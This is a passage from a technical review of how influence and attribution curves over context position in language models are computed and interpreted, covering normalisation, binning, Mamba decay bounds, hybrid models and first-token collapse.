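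| Share of the relevant tokens | 86% | 23% |
| One relevant token compared with the average token | 8 times | 39 times |
| One relevant token compared with one distractor | 50 times | 50 times |

A paper that plots shares would report that relevant text loses most of its influence in long inputs, while one that divides by the average score would report that the same text stands out almost five times as much as it does in short inputs. The model distinguishes a relevant token from a distractor equally well at both lengths.

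Inside a transformer the same arithmetic has real consequences. Attention weights also add up to one, and the model itself does the dividing, so a thinner share means a smaller contribution to the next layer's vectors. *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) derives the general form. If $R$ relevant tokens in a text of $L$ tokens each have weight 1 before normalisation, and every other token has weight $\alpha$, the relevant share is

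$$\frac{R}{R + \alpha (L - R)}$$

which tends to zero as $L$ grows, unless $\alpha$ shrinks as well. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) extends the point to every normalising rule that takes no account of length: once the number of tokens worth selecting grows in proportion to the text, the rule can no longer separate them from the rest.

Even a real loss of attention share does not reliably predict how much performance will drop. In one design that *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* tested, the relevant tokens' share of a softmax budget fell from 99.2 percent at 128 tokens to 6.6 percent at 262,144, and accuracy fell from 98 to 3.5 percent. In another, the share fell further, from 96.2 to 1.4 percent, but accuracy fell only from 87 to 76 percent.

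*LongGuard* (2026) separates the thinning of attention from the effect of length itself. It examines models that flag unsafe text, called guardrails, which tend to miss a short unsafe passage in a long harmless document. The study measured how the attention of the token that gives the verdict was split among the unsafe passage, the surrounding document and the fixed template. As the document grew, attention shifted from the unsafe passage to the rest of the document, not to the template. A control repeated the unsafe passage so that the document no longer diluted it. The passage's share of attention was then higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone does not reduce it.

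Researchers who plot influence curves for several lengths can run a similar check by showing raw scores next to the shares. If the shares fall but the raw scores don't, the drop comes from dividing by the total.

### Texts of different lengths

Shares are larger in short texts, so averaging over texts of different lengths can produce a slope even if no single text has one. Suppose half the texts have 1,000 tokens and half have 4,000, and influence is even within each text. Every token then has a share of 0.1 percent in the short texts and 0.025 percent in the long ones. If researchers align the texts at their first token, the average share is 0.0625 percent for the first 1,000 positions and 0.025 percent after that, which looks like primacy. If they align them at their last token, the last 1,000 positions have the higher average, which looks like recency.

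Qin and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem with a model that summarises television transcripts. Their curve was roughly level but sloped slightly on the left, which they attributed to short texts in the collection. They had avoided the problem in the XLNet analysis by choosing only documents of 1,000 to 1,024 tokens.

The same effect can occur within a single text if researchers score predictions at many points instead of only at the final position. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, a 2026 study of 16 models, does this to get more data. It normalises the scores behind each prediction to sum to one, then averages the shares that each input position received. A token can only affect predictions that come after it, so early tokens' averages include more predictions made from just a few tokens, where shares are large. In a text of 1,000 tokens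 with perfectly even influence behind every prediction, the first token would average 0.75 percent, the middle one 0.14 percent and the last one 0.10 percent. Multiplying each share by the number of input tokens behind that prediction removes this slope, because even influence then gives a value of one at every position.

### Absolute position and distance

A curve can run over absolute position, counted from the start of the input, or over distance, counted back from the final position. Primacy is a statement about position, while a claim about how far back a model draws information is a statement about distance. For an input of $n$ tokens, the two are tied together:

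$$\text{distance} = n - \text{position}$$

If every input has the same length, each position is always the same distance from the end. Herasimchyk and colleagues cut their texts to exactly 256 tokens, so position 1 is always 255 tokens from the end. A high score there could reflect a bias towards the start of the input or towards text 255 tokens back. Testing more texts of the same length cannot show which, so Herasimchyk and colleagues also computed curves at 2,048 tokens. Most of these still had raised influence at both ends.

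*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026), which compares language models with the human brain, gives an example of what a second length can reveal. The study used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. It scored how much each preceding word mattered for predicting the scans from a language model's vectors, and how much it mattered for the model's prediction of the next word. The contexts were 640 words long, or up to 736 when combined with those of neighbouring scans. For next-word prediction, the important words clustered at the end of the context, with a smaller cluster at the start, hundreds of words back.

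They then repeated the analysis with 80-word contexts for two of the models, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters and Gemma with two billion. The large cluster still covered about the last five words. The smaller one had moved with the start of the input and was now 75 to 80 words back, so it reflects position. Someone who saw only these short contexts could have concluded that the models make particular use of text 75 to 80 words back.

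The early cluster is unlikely to come from informative openings, because most contexts began partway through the chapter, with ordinary words of the story rather than the titles and introductions found in texts cut from the beginning of web pages. The scoring method is another possible cause, since Liu and colleagues found that integrated gradients can favour the earliest tokens. But gradient × input, which does not use the path of faded inputs that causes this problem, also gave the early cluster in the long contexts.

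In the same comparison, the last 80 words ranked similarly by importance for next-word prediction in the short and long contexts, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Adding 560 earlier words necessarily changes each word's share of the total, but dividing by a different total does not change how the 80 words rank against each other. For predicting brain activity, the correlation was only about 0.44, so the additional text changed which words mattered.

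The simplest way to separate position from distance is to vary the length. Another way is to keep a sentence at a fixed distance and vary the amount of text before it, which also works for removal tests.

### Bins, sums and means

With 100,000 positions, single-token scores are too noisy to plot, so researchers group them into position bins. The bins can all have the same width, or they can double in width with distance from the end of the text, covering distances 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on. Doubling bins show detail near the end and still fit a long input on one chart. A bin's score can be the sum or the mean of its tokens' scores.

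Take a score that falls as one divided by distance, so that a token 100 positions back scores 0.01:

| Distance | Tokens in bin | Sum | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.091 |
| 16–31 | 16 | 0.71 | 0.044 |
| 32–63 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.022 |
| 64–127 | 64 | 0.70 | 0.011 |
| 512–1,023 | 512 | 0.69 | 0.0014 |

Each bin has twice as many tokens as the one before, but their mean score is about half as large, so the sums are almost equal. The same scores can therefore suggest that the model draws evenly on near and distant text if the chart shows sums, or that influence falls quickly with distance if it shows means. With equal bins of 100 tokens, even the sums fall steeply. Over 1,000 tokens, the nearest bin gets 69 percent of the total and the farthest gets 1.4 percent.

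If the score falls more slowly, sums and means can slope in opposite directions. For a score that falls with the square root of distance, each doubling bin has a sum about 41 percent larger than the previous one, while the mean per token is 29 percent smaller. The sum measures the influence of a whole stretch of text, which matters when deciding whether to keep that stretch in the input. When deciding where to put an important sentence, the mean is more relevant because it measures the influence per token at each distance.

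Some curves count tokens instead of adding up scores. For each context, Proietti and colleagues took the smallest set of words that together held 60 percent of the total score, then plotted how often a word at each distance belonged to that set. This keeps a few extreme scores from dominating the curve, but the result depends on the cut-off. When they lowered it to 10 percent, the selected words were almost all at the end of the context. The early cluster seen at 60 percent consists of words with moderate scores.

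Pooling several predictions also blurs a curve. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* averages the outputs at the last 20 positions before taking the gradient. Each of those outputs has its own nearest token, so a sharp peak at distance zero spreads over 20 tokens. Averaging also lowers the last token's score, because the causal mask lets that token affect only one of the 20 outputs. This hardly matters at the much longer distances the paper studies, but its curve does not reliably show the size of the recency peak.

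### When later tokens have more text to draw on

Bins can also mislead when they compare tokens that had different opportunities. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for documents useful for training models on long inputs. They marked the later tokens that benefit from influence, which they call key tokens, rather than scoring the earlier tokens that exert it.

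A Gemma 4 model predicts every token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from roughly the most recent 4,096 tokens. A token counts as key if the longer context raises its log-probability by more than 2, making it over seven times as probable, and if its log-probability given all the preceding text is above −2, a probability of about 14 percent. The second condition excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full text. The density of a stretch is the fraction of its tokens that are key.

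Jia and colleagues computed the average density in bins of 8,000 tokens for 30,000 long documents, each cut at 128,000 tokens. The density rose from each bin to the next. Later tokens have more distant text available to them. A token at position 5,000 has only about 900 tokens beyond the short context of the most recent 4,096, while one at position 120,000 has about 116,000. Even if a document referred back equally often throughout, more of the later references would have their source outside the short context. The later parts of documents may also depend more on distant text, perhaps because conclusions refer back to what came before. Jia and colleagues say that the curve reflects both document structure and the growing amount of available text, and do not treat it as evidence of an effect of position alone. Giving every token the same amount of additional context would separate the two.

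The slope affects which documents are selected, because Jia and colleagues use a fixed threshold, a density above 5 percent. Measuring only the first half of each document saves more than half the computing time, but it omits the bins with the highest densities, and measuring the full length generally selected more documents. Omitting those bins did little harm, as models trained on documents chosen by their first half scored 56.2 on a set of long-context tests, compared with 55.7 for documents chosen by their second half, where densities are higher.

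### What a paper has to report

A reader needs to know how a paper treats the first token, as well as its order of averaging, bins and input lengths. Transformers often put much of their attention on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens contain. *FocuSFT* (2026) found that a conventionally fine-tuned model put only 13.5 percent of its attention on the content of the context. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that if the first tokens take half of the attention at any length, the loss matters more at a million tokens than at four thousand, because far more positions share the other half.

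Binning can make one such token look like a whole region. Suppose the first token of a 128,000-token text has 20 percent of the influence and the rest is spread evenly. With 16 equal bins, the first bin gets 25 percent and the others get 5 percent each. The first 8,000 tokens then look five times as influential as any later bin, although 7,999 of them have the same influence as the later tokens. Leaving out the first token removes the problem but raises every other share. If the first token had half the total, the other shares would double.

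The effect on average distance is even larger. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) measured the average attention distance of GPT-2's heads, weighting each distance by its attention, and excluded attention to the first token. Suppose the last token of a 1,000-token text gives half its attention to the first token, and the other half has a mean distance of 50. The average distance for that last token is then about 525 tokens with the first token included and 50 without it. Yet there may be almost no attention at a distance of around 525 tokens. For this reason, Proietti and colleagues also report the spread of positions around their average.

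The spread across texts also matters, because an average can hide wide variation or depend on a few texts. Herasimchyk and colleagues give single estimates in their main comparisons, but add confidence intervals in an experiment that weakened the attention layers by a fifth. In the BLOOM model, the share of the first 26 positions fell by 0.74 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.58 to 0.89. In the MPT model, it fell by 0.51 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 1.39 to a rise of 0.53. Both results come from 1,024 texts, so the number of texts alone is not enough to judge how precise a curve is.

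The number of independent texts can also be smaller than it looks. In the Harry Potter experiment, the contexts of consecutive words overlap almost completely. The curve for Llama 3.2 had regular peaks at separate distances, but these disappeared when Proietti and colleagues used recorded stories from a radio programme instead. With only the novel, the peaks would have looked like a property of the model. The number of examples can also vary along the curve. Some contexts near the start of a section were short, so the farthest distances had fewer examples than the nearest. The 2019 study of GPT-2 handled a similar shortage by using only the first 10 tokens of each sentence for one of its measures.

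A curve should be compared with a uniform baseline, which is the result the same procedure would give if every token had equal influence. For shares in equal bins, the baseline is one divided by the number of bins. Qin and colleagues split their documents into eight segments, so an even division would have given each 12.5 percent. The last segment had 53.4 percent, about four times the even share, and the first had less than 0.01 percent, under a thousandth of it. When each bin is twice as wide as the one before, the uniform baseline for sums also doubles from bin to bin, so a flat curve of sums means that influence per token is falling.

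A departure from the baseline does not by itself show that the model is biased, because relevant information in ordinary text is unevenly distributed, and the words just before a prediction usually do matter more. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) controlled for this by shuffling 10 relevant examples among 40 irrelevant ones, so that on average no position was more useful than another. A model without positional bias should then have roughly even gradients across positions. The study tested conventional models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. Both still had the highest scores close to the answer, although the diffusion models' scores were more even.

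## The view that the curve shows how far back a model draws information

The simplest explanation for an influence curve that falls with distance is that the model makes little use of distant text. Researchers who hold this view can also cite evidence beyond the curve itself. Training pushes a model to respond to the tokens that improve its predictions, and in state space models a decline with distance follows from the equations. Models with steep curves also tend to do worse on tasks that depend on early text.

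### The argument from training

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* explains how training should affect the gradients. If an early token adds nothing to what the later text already reveals about the next word, a model that has learned the true probabilities will make the same prediction whatever that token is, so its gradient with respect to the token should be close to zero. If the token does add information, the prediction must depend on it, so the gradient cannot be zero everywhere.

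According to this argument, when the text repeats something, the early mention is right to score low because the model no longer depends on it. The curve then shows how far back the model draws information that isn't repeated later.

The argument depends on how well the model has learned. An undertrained model may ignore distant text that would help it. The curve would then still show how far back the model draws information, but not how far back the text contains useful information.

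### Curves that change with the task

The XLNet study by Qin and colleagues is an early example of this interpretation. The last of the eight 128-token segments held more than half of the influence, and the first held almost none. Influence fell more than threefold on average with each segment further back. XLNet normally blocks gradients from flowing into its memory of earlier segments, but Qin and colleagues removed the block for the measurement, so the block did not directly cause the low scores.

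They concluded that XLNet does not fully exploit its memory, and suggested two reasons. XLNet learned by predicting masked tokens, which rarely requires distant text, and blocking gradients during training may have kept it from learning to use the memory. The memory's design probably contributed too, because each layer can look back only one segment. Information from the first segment therefore needs at least seven of the model's 12 layers to reach the last segment.

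The memory did help somewhat on the same task, judging whether a document supports a statement. It raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 30.0 to 32.9. But the documents in that dataset average about 400 tokens, so the gain is little evidence of whether the model uses text from seven segments back.

Qin and colleagues found it reasonable that the model that summarises television transcripts has a nearly level curve, because a summary has to draw on the whole episode. The contrast with XLNet would be expected if the curves show how far back a model draws information, but the two models also differ in architecture. The summariser attends directly to every part of the transcript as it generates the summary.

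A closer comparison comes from question answering with Longformer, a transformer whose tokens mostly attend to their neighbours. Qin and colleagues found that letting the question's tokens exchange information with the whole document raised the F1 score from 63.7 to 73.0. Models with this feature generally also had a larger share of their gradient on the question. Influence and performance rose together, but the change to the architecture could have caused both.

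### Why influence fades in a state space layer

For state space models, Wang and colleagues proved that influence must eventually fade with distance. Their score is $|\partial y_t / \partial x_s|$, the size of the derivative of a layer's output at position $t$ with respect to its input at an earlier position $s$. Writing out the memory state in full shows where the decline comes from:

$$h_t = \Delta_t b_t(x_t) + \sum_{i<t} \Big( \prod_{r=i+1}^{t} A_r \Big) \Delta_i b_i(x_i)$$

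Token $s$ affects this state in two ways. It adds its own contribution, which the model then multiplies by $A_{s+1}$, $A_{s+2}$ and so on up to $A_t$. In Mamba the token also determines $A_s$, and therefore how much of the older text survives that step. Both effects pass through at least $t-s$ factors below one. If $A_{\max}$ is the largest entry in any of these matrices, then

$$\left| \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s} \right| \le C e^{-\kappa (t-s)} = C A_{\max}^{\,t-s}, \qquad \kappa = \log \frac{1}{A_{\max}}$$

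for a constant $C$ that does not depend on the distance. The proof requires bounded inputs, smooth functions and diagonal matrices with entries strictly between 0 and 1. It covers Mamba and many related models, but not the original form of linear attention, whose factor is exactly 1.

How quickly the bound falls depends heavily on $A_{\max}$:

| Largest entry | Bound halves every | Left after 1,000 tokens | Left after 100,000 tokens |
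|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 tokens | 0.004% | practically nothing |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 tokens | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.999999 | 693,147 tokens | 99.9% | 90% |

If the largest entry were 0.9999, the theorem would allow a nearly flat curve over a thousand tokens. The largest entry alone sets the bound, even if the information carried through all the others fades within a sentence. The constant $C$ also grows as $A_{\max}$ approaches one. The part of $C$ that comes from a token's control over older text contains the factor $A_{\max}/(1-A_{\max})$, which is 99 for an entry of 0.99 and 9,999 for 0.9999.

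The result is an upper bound, so it can show that influence is small but not that it is large. It also covers only one layer. With two layers, a token's influence can travel part of the way in the first and the rest in the second. A distance of 1,000 can be split in 1,001 ways, so if both layers have a largest entry of 0.99, the factor that depends on distance rises from 0.000043 to 0.043. Each further layer loosens the bound again. The bound still declines exponentially at long enough distances, but for a deep model it may be almost uninformative at the distances that matter in practice.

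### What Mamba does in practice

The decline can be measured in complete models. In Mamba, the logarithm of the score falls roughly linearly with distance, even before training. Wang and colleagues also compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of open transformers, at about 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Mamba's influential tokens clustered near the end of the text, while Pythia's scores were high at both ends and low in the middle. Within the nearest 128 tokens, the ratio of Mamba's scores to Pythia's fell roughly exponentially with distance.

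Their needle test, described earlier, checked whether this matters for performance by hiding statements such as "The capital of France is Madrid" in long documents. Mamba-Codestral-7B had trouble with early statements, as one would expect from the Mamba curves. The transformer results match less well, since someone who took Pythia's curve as typical would expect Mistral to miss statements in the middle. The curves Wang and colleagues compared came from models that were not in the needle test, so the test does not link a model's curve to its own mistakes.

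An experiment that changed the decay directly gives stronger support. If decay makes Mamba forget, removing some of it should help the model remember. Wang and colleagues fixed one entry of $A_t$ at 1, so that part of the state never decays. They trained small models to look up values in a list of key–value pairs, within sequences of 1,024 tokens. With 256 pairs, the accuracy of a two-layer model rose from 36 to 56 percent. When they instead fixed an entry at 0, which erases part of the state at each step, accuracy was 37 percent.

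The gain was larger in a four-layer model, where fixing one entry at 1 and another at 0 raised accuracy from 34 to 82 percent. Wang and colleagues argue that the zero helps because vectors at different positions become too alike as layers accumulate, and an entry that keeps only the current token counteracts this. A model can therefore lose distant information even when influence does not decay, because the tokens' vectors become too similar to distinguish.

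Another experiment shows why high influence at the end need not mean that the information came from there. Wang and colleagues turned small images into sequences of 1,024 pixels and trained three-layer models to name the object after reading the last pixel. They then replaced some pixels with random noise:

| Pixels replaced | Mamba accuracy | Transformer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 58.0% |
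| First 32 | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| 32 in the middle | 51.5% | 49.8% |
| Last 32 | 12.6% | 53.5% |

Noise in the last row of the image brought Mamba's accuracy close to the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes. But the bottom row of a photograph can hardly contain most of what identifies a horse, so the model must have used the rest of the image to reach 67 percent. The noise probably disrupted what its state had already stored. Mamba was most sensitive to the end of the image, but damage to a row about 500 pixels back also lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, so it used information from that far back too.

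### Mamba Mean Distance

Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, condensed the reach of a Mamba layer into a single number. If one holds the layer's control quantities at their values for a given text, its output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights play the same role as attention weights. For an input of $L$ tokens, the weight of token $j$ in the last output is

$$\alpha_{L,j} = C_L \Big( \prod_{k=j+1}^{L} A_k \Big) B_j$$

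where $B_j$ controls what token $j$ adds to the state and $C_L$ what the last position reads from it. Mamba Mean Distance divides the absolute weights by their total and uses them to average the distances:

$$\text{MMD} = \sum_{j \le L} \frac{|\alpha_{L,j}|}{\sum_k |\alpha_{L,k}|}\,(L-j)$$

Ben-Kish and colleagues computed the mean distance for language models with 80 million parameters, averaging over all layers, all channels and 100 texts. The mean distance grew with the input, but it became a much smaller fraction of the input's length. Models trained on longer texts had larger mean distances.

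A fixed rate of forgetting would make the fraction fall as the input gets longer. If each step multiplies the weight by 0.99, the mean distance levels off at 99 tokens. That is about 10 percent of a 1,000-token input and 1 percent of a 10,000-token one, although the model treats the last few hundred tokens the same way in both cases. With equal weights, the fraction would stay at about half for any length.

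In a real Mamba model, the decay rate varies from token to token. The product of the factors equals $\exp(A \sum_k \Delta_k)$, where $A$ is a learned negative number. A token with $\Delta_k$ near zero barely enters the state and barely weakens what is already there. A token's influence therefore fades with the sum of $\Delta_k$ over later tokens, and only indirectly with their number, so a hundred filler tokens with small $\Delta_k$ can weaken it less than ten tokens with large $\Delta_k$.

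Ben-Kish and colleagues therefore removed the tokens with the lowest $\Delta$ before they entered the layers with the longest mean distance. Without retraining, the model could then handle much longer inputs than it was trained on. As in the experiment with the fixed entries, a change aimed at the decay improved the use of long texts, which makes it more plausible that the measured decay describes a real limit on the model.

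The average is a cruder measure because it mixes layers that only process nearby words with the few that carry information over long distances, and those few may be all the model needs. It also treats each layer separately, so it does not track information that moves part of the way in one layer and farther in the next.

MambaLRP, the LRP method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, follows relevance through the whole network, and they used it to examine Mamba's long-range abilities. Within a single layer, however, it relies on the same weights. It gives each token a contribution of $\alpha_{L,j}$ times its input, which leaves out the second effect in Wang and colleagues' proof. A curve made with these scores would show which tokens supply the content, but not a later token's ability to erase it.

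### Gradient profiles of hybrid models

Many recent models are hybrids that alternate full attention with layers that need less computation, either sliding-window attention or a recurrent memory. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* uses an influence curve to explain how such models learn. The curve shows average gradient norms measured in Llama-3.1-8B, not in the hybrids. The justification is the argument from training, that if the curve reflects dependencies in the text, one well-trained model can stand in for another.

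The curve was still clearly raised between 512 and 2,048 tokens and became flat beyond that. This led to the prediction that the full-attention layers in a hybrid with a 2,048-token sliding window would gain little from learning to look farther back, since the window already covers most of the useful text. With a 128-token window, they would have to learn this early in training.

Experiments on the hybrids supported the prediction. In a model with the large window, the attention head that later specialised in retrieving needles received little training signal until about step 1,500. Heads in models with smaller windows began receiving it much sooner. The lag in long-context performance shrank as training continued, so the large window mainly delayed learning of the skill.

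Text beyond 2,048 tokens matters despite the flat part of the curve. When the researchers restricted the full-attention layers of the trained hybrids to about 2,048 tokens, predictions that depend on long context became much worse. Applying the same limit to the layers that need less compute hardly changed these predictions, even when those layers had a recurrent memory that could in principle reach back indefinitely. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that such memories are biased towards recent text.

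Both results can be true because few predictions depend on distant text. The test used only tokens that Llama-3.1-8B predicts much better from the full document than from a short stretch of it. On average, a document had about 13,300 tokens, and 78 of them, or roughly one in 170, met this criterion. These tokens will barely affect an influence curve averaged over ordinary predictions, however strongly each depends on an early passage.

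The level of the flat part is also uncertain. The paper takes the curve's value at 4,096 tokens as its baseline and treats anything near it as no usable signal, so the measured signal at 4,096 tokens is zero by construction. But the paper lists broad cues about topic and style among the causes of the baseline, and a model that responds to these cues is using distant text. A low baseline can also add up over a long document. If the nearest 2,000 tokens average ten times the baseline, 20,000 distant tokens at the baseline have the same total influence.

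A more basic problem is which output the score differentiates. The main text refers to the logit used for prediction, but the appendix shows that the score differentiates the sum of all logits. The sum captures only the shift shared by all logits, which softmax ignores. The score therefore measures only the part of the change in the logits that does not affect the prediction.

In the earlier toy model, the word "rained" cannot affect the prediction, but it gets 10 percent of the total when one differentiates the sum. Differentiating the sum can also hide a real effect. Raising the logit of "Ilse" by 1 and lowering that of "the" by 1 changes the prediction but leaves the sum unchanged.

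The paper acknowledges in a footnote that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, and argues that such shifts carry no independent training signal. That is true, but it also means training does not directly penalize a distant token's effect on the sum of the logits. The curve may still be roughly right, because all logits come from the same final vector, and a token that changes the prediction will usually change the sum somewhat too. Repeating the measurement with the log-probability of the next token would show whether the drop at 2,048 tokens remains.

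### When training changes a model's reach

If a model's use of distant text is partly learned, further training should be able to change it without changing the architecture. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, found such a change after fine-tuning hybrid models on chain-of-thought examples, which spell out the steps of a solution. In one needle test with 256,000 tokens, a nine-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 67.2 to 9.4 percent. Ordinary instruction tuning, without these steps, raised it to 78.4 percent.

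In a related model with five billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues measured the average distance over which each attention head looks back. After the chain-of-thought training, this distance shortened in 25 of the 32 heads in the most affected layer, and the model's accuracy on a harder needle test fell from 75.2 to 65.4 percent. Restoring the original weights for queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, raised accuracy to 76.4 percent. Errors increased as attention distances shortened, as expected if these distances reflect how far back a model draws information. But Zhou and colleagues chose this layer because so many of its heads had changed, so it may overstate the shift in the whole model.

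They also plotted gradients against distance, but these are not influence scores:

$$g(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{t,t-\tau}} \right|, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{t,s}} = a_{t,s}\, G_t \cdot (v_s - \bar v_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, and $e_{t,s}$ is the number that softmax turns into the attention weight $a_{t,s}$. $G_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the head's output, and $\bar v_t$ is the weighted average of the values that the head currently reads. The formula gives how strongly training pushes a head to attend more or less to a token at distance $\tau$. The push is almost zero when the head gives a distant token almost no weight, even if attending to that token would greatly improve the prediction.

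The measured values fell roughly exponentially in a two-billion-parameter hybrid. Zhou and colleagues also offer a proof that they must, but it bounds the average of the signed gradients, whereas $g$ averages their absolute values. Large positive and negative gradients could cancel in the signed average and still produce a large $g$. The evidence for the decline is therefore the measurement. The decline helps explain why a model might not learn to look far back, but it does not show how much the finished model's output depends on distant tokens.

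### What the view has to assume

An influence curve measures context use only if small changes to an embedding affect the model's predictions the way real changes to the text do. The argument from training does not guarantee this, because training teaches a model what to predict at the embeddings of real words, not between them. A model could make the same prediction after "Ilse" and after "Omar" and still be very sensitive to small changes in either embedding. Its prediction could also barely respond to small changes in either embedding but change abruptly between the two.

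One also has to assume that the most influential tokens supply the information. Mamba's collapse after noise is added to the last row of an image shows that the most influential tokens can be different from the ones that supply the information.

The view also requires that the average curve resemble the curves for the predictions of interest. An average dominated by words that any model could complete from the last sentence is of little use to a lawyer asking about a clause on page 3. Curves computed only for predictions that need distant text would be more informative, and comparing them with curves for ordinary predictions would show how much is lost by averaging.

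Finally, for this view to hold, the curve's shape must come from what the model does with the text. Mamba's curve declines even before training, and untrained transformers can also have uneven curves. In an untrained model, a low score may correctly show that a distant token has little effect, but it cannot show that the model has learned that the token is unhelpful.

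## The view that the curve mostly shows the model's architecture

In the untrained transformers that researchers have measured, influence is already high at both ends of the text and lower in between, even though the weights are still random. On one view, a trained model's U-shaped curve also comes mostly from the architecture, because the causal mask raises the influence of the first tokens, the residual connections raise the influence of the last one, and the content of the text has little effect.

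### A U shape from three tokens

The effect appears in a two-layer model small enough to work out by hand. Its input is "Ilse", "rained" and "by", from the story of the hidden key. Suppose attention is uniform, so each token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. "Ilse" attends only to itself, "rained" splits its attention equally between "Ilse" and itself, and "by" splits its attention equally among all three. Attention rollout then yields each token's share of influence at the final position.

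Consider first a model without residual connections. After the first layer, the vector at "rained" is half "Ilse" and the vector at "by" is one third "Ilse". In the second layer, "by" takes a third of each vector, so the share of "Ilse" is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 0.61$$

The same calculation gives 0.28 for "rained" and 0.11 for "by". Influence falls from the first token to the last because "Ilse" contributes to all three vectors that "by" attends to in the second layer, while "by" contributes to only one.

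We can add residual connections by having each layer keep half of the old vector and take the other half from attention. At each layer, "by" then keeps $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$ of its own vector, so its share after two layers is 0.44. "Ilse" has 0.32 and "rained" has 0.24. The middle token now has the least influence, although the calculation doesn't depend on what the words are.

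The result depends on the number of layers and on the weight that attention gets in each:

| Weight on attention | Layers | "Ilse" | "rained" | "by" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connections) | 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| 1/2 | 10 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 1/10 | 10 | 30% | 19% | 50% |

The U shape is gone after four layers when attention has half the weight, but is still there after ten layers when attention has a tenth. A theory therefore needs realistic values for these weights to explain the curves of real models, which have dozens of layers.

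### Collapse onto the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the pattern in the first row of the table becomes extreme in deep models, even if attention is not uniform. In a model with a causal mask and no residual connections, rollout gives the first token a share that approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows. After $t$ layers, the share of any later token $j$ is at most

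$$C\,\big(1 - (j-1)\varepsilon\big)^t$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is a positive lower limit on the attention weights.

The proof relies on softmax never giving a weight of exactly zero. Every token therefore attends at least slightly to the first token at every layer, while the first token can attend only to itself. Influence that reaches the first token stays there, and all other tokens keep losing influence. Wu and colleagues also assume that the query and key matrices, and the products of the value matrices, stay within fixed bounds. The bounds on the query and key matrices keep the attention weights from shrinking towards zero.

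Sliding-window layers slow the collapse but do not prevent it, because information can still pass from one window to the next. If the first $K$ tokens can all attend to one another, influence collapses onto that whole group. Attention sinks are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. Trained models have them where the theorem would lead us to expect them. With sliding windows, the sink is at the first token of the text rather than the first token of each window, and when the first $K$ tokens can all attend to one another, the whole group acts as a sink.

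Positional encodings can work against the collapse. ALiBi, for example, lowers each attention score in proportion to distance, so the weight in a single layer falls exponentially. Over several layers, however, influence can cover a distance in many different steps. For a model with $t+1$ layers, Wu and colleagues found that influence at distance $x$ is proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x} e^{-mx}$$

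where $m$ sets the rate of decay. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to divide the distance among the layers. The product peaks near $x = t/(e^m - 1)$. If attention falls by 20 percent with each token, every additional layer moves the peak about four tokens farther back. The curve then has a hump instead of a U shape, unless the text is so short that the peak falls at its beginning.

Trained language models do not show the predicted collapse. Wu and colleagues left a theory of residual connections to later work, but they tested these connections in small networks that had to find the item matching a query among eight labelled items. In training, the matching item was equally likely to be at any position. At test time, two positions held identical items with different labels, and the networks were scored on which label they gave.

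Without residual connections or positional encodings, accuracy was higher when the correct label was at the first position than at the last. The gap grew from 7.7 percentage points with two layers to 10.6 with six. Residual connections raised the gap to 26.6 points in the two-layer network but cut it to 1.5 points in a ten-layer one, so they do not simply cancel the effect of the mask.

### The curve of an untrained model

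In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derived the curve that a transformer should have before training. With random weights, queries and keys are unrelated, so Chowdhury treats attention as uniform, as in the three-token example. Tracing influence back from the final position is then a random walk that, at each layer, jumps to any position up to the current one with equal probability. On average, each jump lands halfway back to the start of the text.

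Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the text's length, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Without residual connections, a model with $H$ layers has the influence density

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, the density is flat, so the first tenth of the text has a tenth of the influence. That share rises to 33 percent with two layers, 60 percent with three and 92 percent with five. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the first token would have about 99.99 percent of the influence after 24 layers.

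Residual connections allow the walk to stay where it is. If attention has weight $\lambda$ in every layer, the density becomes

$$\rho(x) = (1-\lambda)^H\, \delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H} \binom{H}{r} \lambda^r (1-\lambda)^{H-r}\, \frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

Here $\delta(1-x)$ stands for a spike at the final token. Its size, $(1-\lambda)^H$, is the probability that the walk never moves. Each term of the sum covers the walks that move exactly $r$ times.

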